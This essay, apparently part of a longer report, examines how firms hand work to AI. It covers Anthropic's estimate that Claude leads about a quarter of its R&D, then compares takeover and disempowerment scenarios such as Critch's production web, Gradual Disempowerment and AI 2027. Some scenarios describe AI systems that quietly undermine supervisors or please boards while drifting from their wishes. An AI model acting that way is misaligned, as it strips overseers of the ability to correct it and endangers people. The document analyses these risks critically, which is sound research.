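The fastest known handover is at Anthropic, which estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March. According to the report, Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully on its own. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

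"Leads" means people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale designed by Epoch AI.

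Claude was therefore grading its own role and may have overestimated it. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has a reason to welcome a high number. However, if Claude was consistently too generous, it would have inflated the February figure as well, so the rise is better evidence than the level. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

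A rise from 1% to 26% in six months corresponds to a Δ of about 7 a year, far above any rate in the table. Anthropic could move this fast because it was handing over its own work and didn't have to win customers from anyone. The pace may not last, since the remaining tasks are probably harder.

The gain in results has been smaller than the rise in delegation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration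 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative.

Limited human attention may be holding Anthropic back. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. A company in this position has a strong incentive to let AI do more of the coordination and checking.

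### Why electric motors took 40 years

The best-known argument for slow change comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David's study of factory electrification. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about another 20 years to reach half, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.15.

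Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The motor still turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts, so the factory gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. But that often meant building a new factory, and many owners had old ones that still made money.

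Many firms now use AI like that single large motor. If the claims firm gives its handlers a better assistant but keeps its forms, approvals and departments, it will gain little. To gain more, it has to rewrite its rules, clean up its records and decide who is responsible for what. That could take years, even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

The comparison has limits, because the claims firm doesn't need a new building and AI can do some of the reorganizing itself, such as documenting procedures and connecting old databases. David also found that the new factory designs spread first in young, fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway. New firms could have the same advantage today.

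### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this argument to AI in general. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. They argue that invention can be very fast, while changing how people work usually takes decades. Safety adds delay, because firms need evidence that a system works before they trust it with consequential decisions, and some of that evidence comes only from experience. They also note that many people can adopt a technology but use it very little.

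The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey fit this description. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, one of the Anthropic economists who had found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, reached the same result with newer data. McCrory attributes this to AI's abilities being "stubbornly jagged". The US government's list of occupations includes none in which Claude handles all the tasks.

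The main evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is the speed of change in software, especially at Anthropic. They could reasonably reply that an AI developer is the easiest case, because its staff are experts, its work is digital and it doesn't have to wait for a supplier. Their argument looks strong for hospitals, banks and insurers over the next few years. It is weaker for industries where a new firm can start without old systems or a license.

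### Other brakes

**Liability** makes firms cautious. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But firms can often accept such costs because automation saves them more. In the earlier example, replacing a handler saved the claims firm $40,000 a year and added $10,000 in risk, so the risk would have to quadruple before the firm had reason to keep its handlers. Only the chief executive's job was too risky to automate.

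Regulation can stop a firm from taking a step. In California, a health insurer can't let AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, because state law requires a licensed health professional to make that decision. Such rules slow the move to the second stage, but an insurer under cost pressure will tend to give the professional as little time per case as the law allows.

Failed projects are common. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk controls. Klarna's partial return to human customer service shows that firms can delegate too much to AI even in successful projects. Failures slow the average firm, but competitors will copy the projects that work, and a project that failed with a 2025 model may succeed with a later one.

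**Financing** became a more serious constraint in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in November that worries about financing and the returns on AI spending had contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares. If investors pull back, developers may build fewer data centers and charge more. In the claims firm, AI to replace one handler costs about $20,000 a year. If that doubled, the net saving after risk would fall from $30,000 to $10,000. The firm would still gain by automating but would have much less reason to hurry. A downturn could also speed up automation, since firms under financial pressure look for jobs to cut. AI adoption may also continue after a crash, as internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000.

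### Firms that start without staff

Most of these obstacles apply to firms that already have employees, old systems and a reputation to lose. A new firm has nobody to dismiss and no departments to reorganize. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old in Hangzhou who used about 80 AI agents to set up a business selling custom baseball caps abroad. Zhang was new to international e-commerce. He set up the process from design to delivery in two months, received orders from Europe and the United States less than two months after the store opened, and can now produce more than 2,000 designs a month.

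Xinhua gives no sales or profit figures, so it is unclear whether the business can last. It still has a human founder. Even the start-ups in *AI-Native Firms* were only about 25% smaller than comparable firms. Caps are also an easy product to start with. A new insurer needs a license, capital and customers who trust it to pay claims years later, none of which AI agents can produce in two months.

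Existing firms can also move quickly where their work is already digital and easy to measure. Xinhua reports that more than 80 agents at a factory of the telecommunications company ZTE decide which materials go to which point on the production line, and when. Every night, one agent moves the materials needed for the next day's orders closer to the line. The distance traveled to collect materials fell from over 400 kilometers a month to about 160. This is third-stage delegation, and ZTE adopted it without first automating all its frontline work.

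### Which steps look fast and which slow

| Step | Existing firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|
| To stage 1: staff use AI as a tool | Fast, because the work stays organized as before | Immediate |
| To stage 2: AI does frontline jobs | Fast in software; slower in regulated or physical work | Possible from the first day if the work is digital |
| To stage 3: AI coordinates the work | Fast in warehouses and on platforms; slow in most offices | Faster, because there are no departments to merge |
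| To stage 4: AI makes executive decisions | Slow, at least formally | Slow while a founder wants to stay in charge |
| To stage 5: AI-run organization | Slowest | Possible without passing through the earlier stages, but the first attempts lost money |

The first step is already well advanced. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that reported using AI. Staff can start using it before their employer decides to.

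The second step could take less than two years in a software company and more than ten in a hospital. The third is the hardest to predict, because it depends on both how well AI can coordinate work and how quickly firms reorganize. If AI suddenly gets better at coordination, offices that have moved slowly for years could come under pressure from competitors with hardly any managers.

The fourth step looks slow because firms can't test strategic decisions cheaply, company law often requires human directors, and the best models still sometimes go bankrupt in CEO-Bench. But competition might shorten it in practice. If firms that immediately follow their AI's recommendations keep beating firms that debate them for a month, boards may stop debating long before they give an AI the title of chief executive.

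## Scenarios of firms passing to full AI operation

No company has yet delegated enough to AI to show what happens after a board stops debating its AI's recommendations. Only scenarios describe the whole path, tracing step by step how firms might pass to full AI operation and what would follow. Two early scenarios are about a hamburger chain and a battery maker.

### Two forerunners

Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) begins at Burger-G, a fast-food chain whose restaurants range from excellent to chaotic. To make them all run well, the chain installs a program called Manna in one restaurant. Manna tracks sales through the cash registers, predicts when the trash cans will fill up, and tells each worker through a headset what to do next, one small step at a time. After one worker cleans the restroom, Manna may send another to inspect it. Worker performance nearly doubles. The chain then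 cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid store staff, mostly managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year. Other chains install similar software because they can't compete without it.

Manna can do more with each version. In Brain's second chapter, version 3 can fire people and version 4 can hire contractors. To get a parking lot repainted, it collects bids from the contractors' own systems, checks references and pays a deposit in less than ten seconds. Employers' systems also exchange performance records, so a worker fired by one system can hardly find another job.

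In Brain's story, most frontline workers keep their jobs for about another decade, until cheap computer vision lets robots do physical work. Manna then directs the robots as it once directed people. In the American half of the story, the unemployed end up in windowless welfare blocks, while a rich minority controls business, government and the robotic police. An earlier edition of *Manna* dated the first steps, with rival chains adopting the software by 2012 and nearly every large employer of minimum-wage workers using something like it by about 2014.

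Burger-G's executives never lose control of the company, and its founder gets richer at every step. The story shows that a firm can automate almost all its work under real human direction and still treat people terribly.

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) describes a company that replaces its workers and chief executive, and eventually has no human owners or customers either. The company makes batteries for electric cars, and everyone connected with it wants something besides profit. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits and leaves fewer people whose wishes the company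 has to serve. Finally, an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted much of this himself. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person. He thought the link to people could break by accident if the chain became very long and each firm served the next slightly badly. For example, if each of 100 firms passed on 99% of what people at the end of the chain wanted, only 37% would get through. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive too suddenly for a whole economy to form around it first.

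### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells one story in three versions. In version 1a, AI takes over management first:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
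2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle some conflicts.
3. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that automate fewer of their decisions fall behind.
4. The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
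5. One company builds an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the staff at most firms in the web, and the staff receive generous retirement packages.
6. Banks with human managers are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would have helped them follow what the firms do.
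7. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone.
8. People eventually agree that the companies' goals endanger them, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humanity dies out.

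In Version 1b, coding assistants first replace engineers and some chief technology officers, and firms use them to build software that negotiates deals. After the web forms as before, one company builds a management assistant that decides what the coding software should make next.

Banks and governments resist more in version 1c. Some banks automate and keep the web's companies as customers. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their goals will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs too or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

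All three versions end in extinction because each involves the same pressure to produce more, faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

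People who blame the individual AI systems will try to give each one strong objections to harming people, while those who blame the competition will look for ways to reduce it, such as agreements between firms. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and probably necessary, though he admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable.

In version 1a, human direction probably becomes nominal earlier than the board members realize. They start to worry at step 7, but they lose most of their independent information at step 3, when the software replaces the managers who could have contradicted it.

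### Would an aligned chief executive tell the board?

Critch describes the companies as aiming roughly to maximize production. In comments on the story, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked why any firm would have this aim if its AI was aligned, meaning that it tried to do what the firm's owners wanted. He argued that an aligned firm could automate completely, trade as fast as the others and then pass the proceeds to its shareholders. If the firm was heading for disaster, its AI chief executive would explain the problem to the board. If food and oxygen ran short, the AI would try to secure them.

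Critch answered that by then the board would have told the AI to stop asking. In this scenario, the board and the AI at first hold regular check-ins, which keep the AI's decisions close to what the board wants. But the check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to do more without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle to such a deal.

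Christiano replied that this AI was misaligned. In his view, an AI that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree because small imperfections can add up. For example, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives a number very close to zero. This calculation applies only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Alexander's long chain of firms requires the same conditions.

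Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs to keep looking after people in a competitive economy. Christiano thought it costs very little. By his estimate, someone who saves 95% while everyone else saves 99% would still have about half of their original share after the economy grew 10,000-fold. Critch expected ruthless firms to gain much more than Christiano did in the early years, through a series of advantages that each look too small to regulate.

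How much check-ins slow a firm's growth matters in the same way. If they reduce growth by two percentage points a year, competitors need about 35 years to double in size relative to the firm. If they reduce it by 20 points, competitors need three and a half years. A board could tolerate the smaller reduction for a long time, but not the larger one. Another commenter suggested that the whole dispute might depend on whether check-ins continue to take little time and labor as AI improves. If a small team can always do one in a couple of days, good institutions might be able to keep such firms under control indefinitely.

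Carl Shulman, an AI safety researcher, argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced a large share of the world's output, he reasoned, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown and afford it. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century.

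Christiano's objection is convincing about the story's ending, because a need for speed does not explain why an AI that cares about its owners would let them suffocate. Critch is more convincing about the middle of the story, where boards, without being deceived, give up the time and information they need to judge decisions. That loss is enough to make human direction nominal, even if Christiano is right that the ending requires a badly misaligned AI.

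### Why firms might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process without following any particular company. It argues that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Human workers can also strike, quit or avoid an industry they consider harmful, while a harmful company with AI workers would not face this resistance.

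They give four reasons for firms to hand over work and authority:

- Companies that insist on strict human oversight would be slower than competitors that don't, perhaps too slow to survive.
- An employer can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers of people have to follow rules on wages and safety and pay social contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs.
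- Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so people become less able to compete even before the AI is ready.

In a mild outcome, people could be richer than today, through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a severe one, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, leaving some people unable to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues don't say which rank of employee would be replaced first or how long any of this would take.

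*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) presents much the same kind of firm as an improvement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but Google could make as many copies of an AI version of him as it could run. The copies would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central AI would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the AI Pichai. That is more than $3 million for each manager replaced, so the argument depends on better decisions rather than saved salaries.

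Patel expects such a firm to have no internal conflicts of interest, because every manager would want what the chief executive wants. Tests by Srinivasan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their coding agents left safety problems for each other to solve even though they all ran on the same model.

Patel sees a larger conflict between the AI, which would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". Profits and losses would still discipline the firm, but its owners could not tell from them whether it was pursuing profit in a way they would accept. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

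### An AI developer and a government

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer that uses its own models to speed up research:

1. In early 2026, AI assistants make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster.
2. By January 2027, a better model triples the original pace, and every researcher has in effect become the manager of an AI team.
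3. In March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. It keeps its engineers to manage them.
4. In April, people need several days to check what the model does in one. An older model helps them supervise it.
5. By June, OpenBrain contains what amounts to a corporation of AIs, with its own departments and managers. Most employees can't contribute anything useful, and some do harm by micromanaging.
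6. Over the next few months, the AI also advises on budgets and on relations with the government. Executives trust it more as its short-term advice turns out well.

At step 5, research would still slow by half without people, but many of the best researchers' ideas are ones the AI tested and rejected weeks earlier. *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, a summary of the scenario, describes a later model that quietly undermines its supervisors while preparing to shape its successor.

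*Introducing AI 2027* describes two endings. If the AI is misaligned, it could move against humanity as early as 2030, once it can run enough of the economy without people. If it is aligned, a few dozen technology executives and American officials hold most of the power. Before publication, Kokotajlo had moved his own median forecast for the explosive growth in AI's abilities from 2027 to 2028, and the team later pushed back its forecast for the superhuman coder.

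Sahoo (2026) applies the idea to governments in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In this scenario, AI directs public money towards whatever crisis attracts the most attention. Officials who plan for distant problems keep getting reassigned to emergencies and eventually leave. After that, few people in government know enough to challenge the AI. Elections continue, but representatives mostly vote to approve what the AI recommends.

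In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they adopt common safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures come from equations, and no real government has gone through the process. Sahoo's proposed remedy, a long-term planning budget that nobody can divert in an emergency, may be more useful to companies than the time estimates. The claims firm could protect a small team of experienced handlers in the same way.

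### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such stories underestimate how people would react. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both accounts, he writes, each problem makes the next one worse, almost nothing counteracts this, and people look on while they lose control.

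Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance in future because many of the jobs at risk belong to skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. He adds that whether the public blames AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. If so, chief executives who attribute job cuts to AI to please investors may be helping to create that resistance.

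Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers, the Chinese government keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary standards. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and that *AI 2027*, with its rivalry between America and China, may be closer to reality on this point.

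Jedlička's larger idea is a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes society before the AI exists. If enough voters, workers and officials act on that expectation, they could redirect or stop the technology and so make the forecast false.

The critique is fair, but it weakens some scenarios more than others. Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Critch's version 1c includes worried regulators and citizens who demand a shutdown. Their efforts fail mostly because Critch assumes that no group of countries acts together. Jedlička shows that people often resist new technology, but he doesn't show that they usually win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that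 events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

### The scenarios side by side

Few of these writers say exactly when human direction becomes nominal, so the third column is based on the four conditions of information, time, competence and a workable alternative.

| Scenario | What goes first | When human direction becomes nominal | How long it takes | What drives it | How it ends |
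|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger chain | Store managers | Never, for executives and owners | More than ten years | Lower costs, then competition | A rich minority rules, and the unemployed live in welfare blocks |
| Battery maker | The inventor, then workers | After software replaces the chief executive, and fully once a fund replaces human owners | No dates | Profit | The economy grows without serving anyone |
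| Production web 1a | Managers | When boards depend on the software for information | A few years for the last staff; otherwise no dates | Competition to produce | Extinction |
| Production web 1b | Engineers | Probably later than in 1a, when software also takes over management | As in 1a | Competition to produce | Extinction |
| Production web 1c | Managers, while banks also automate | As in 1a, despite extra reports to regulators | As in 1a | Competition between firms and between countries | Extinction |
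| Gradual disempowerment | No fixed order | As firms reduce oversight to keep up | No dates | Competition, cheap copies and lighter regulation | People lose influence, and perhaps the means to live |
| Firm of copied executives | All ranks are AI from the start | At once, for shareholders who know almost nothing | No dates | The advantages of copying | Larger and faster firms |
| OpenBrain | Coders | From about June 2027, when staff can't keep up | About six months from AI teams to a corporation of AIs | A race with other companies and China | AI turns on humanity, or a small group holds power |
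| Government by AI | Officials who plan ahead | When nobody can challenge the AI's advice | 15 to 35 years | Attention to visible crises | Elections continue but decide little |

### Which steps have happened

Software now manages many people, including Uber's drivers and Amazon's warehouse workers, much as Brain imagined. AI managers can also deal with suppliers, as Mona did at the Stockholm café. When the San Francisco store dismissed a worker for lateness in 2026, the AI had to be reminded of its own policy, and people carried out the decision. In Brain's story, Manna dismissed a worker without a reminder, and the human security guards only held the papers and walked him to his car.

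OpenBrain's early steps resemble what has happened at Anthropic. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads part of its research, and employees struggle to read everything their agents produce. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That falls between OpenBrain's speedups of 1.5 times in early 2026 and three times in January 2027, although METR's figure and OpenBrain's measure different things. People at Anthropic still set the broad direction.

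Junior hiring has slowed, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect if firms were cutting back on training people for work that AI may soon do, but the slowdown could have other causes.

The evidence is much thinner for the steps that take control away from people. Critch's argument depends on firms with careful oversight losing business to firms without it, and nobody has measured whether they do. Plumb's survey even found a shift in the opposite direction, with fewer organizations willing to let agents change live systems without review in August 2026 than in July. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, people did review a smaller share of code changes as output grew. This resembles a board giving up its check-ins on a small scale, but the reviews covered code rather than the direction of the company.

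Other steps in the scenarios are still assumptions. No group of automated companies supplies all its own needs, and in the tests so far, AI chief executives have often lost money. The scenarios also assume that these weaknesses will disappear before governments, owners or customers react. AI has been improving fast enough to make it reasonable to assume that the weaknesses will disappear, but that progress is little evidence of how soon people will react.

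### How much a scenario can establish

A good scenario can show how an outcome could happen without anything strange at any step. In Critch's, managers, boards and regulators all behave in familiar ways, and no AI needs to plan a takeover. A scenario can also reveal which assumption matters most. Christiano's questions were useful because the story was specific enough for him to identify the meeting that should have taken place.

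A detailed scenario tends to feel more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance. Critch partly avoids this problem by showing that the order of the steps can change without changing the result. His three versions are still not independent evidence, because they all assume that competition rewards less oversight and that governments fail to cooperate, and all three fail if either assumption is wrong.

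Dates make a scenario easier to test. Critch's story could remain unconfirmed for decades without being proven wrong. But OpenBrain's employees become managers of AI teams in January 2027 and can no longer keep up by June, so it should be clear by summer 2027 whether the leading developers are following the same path.
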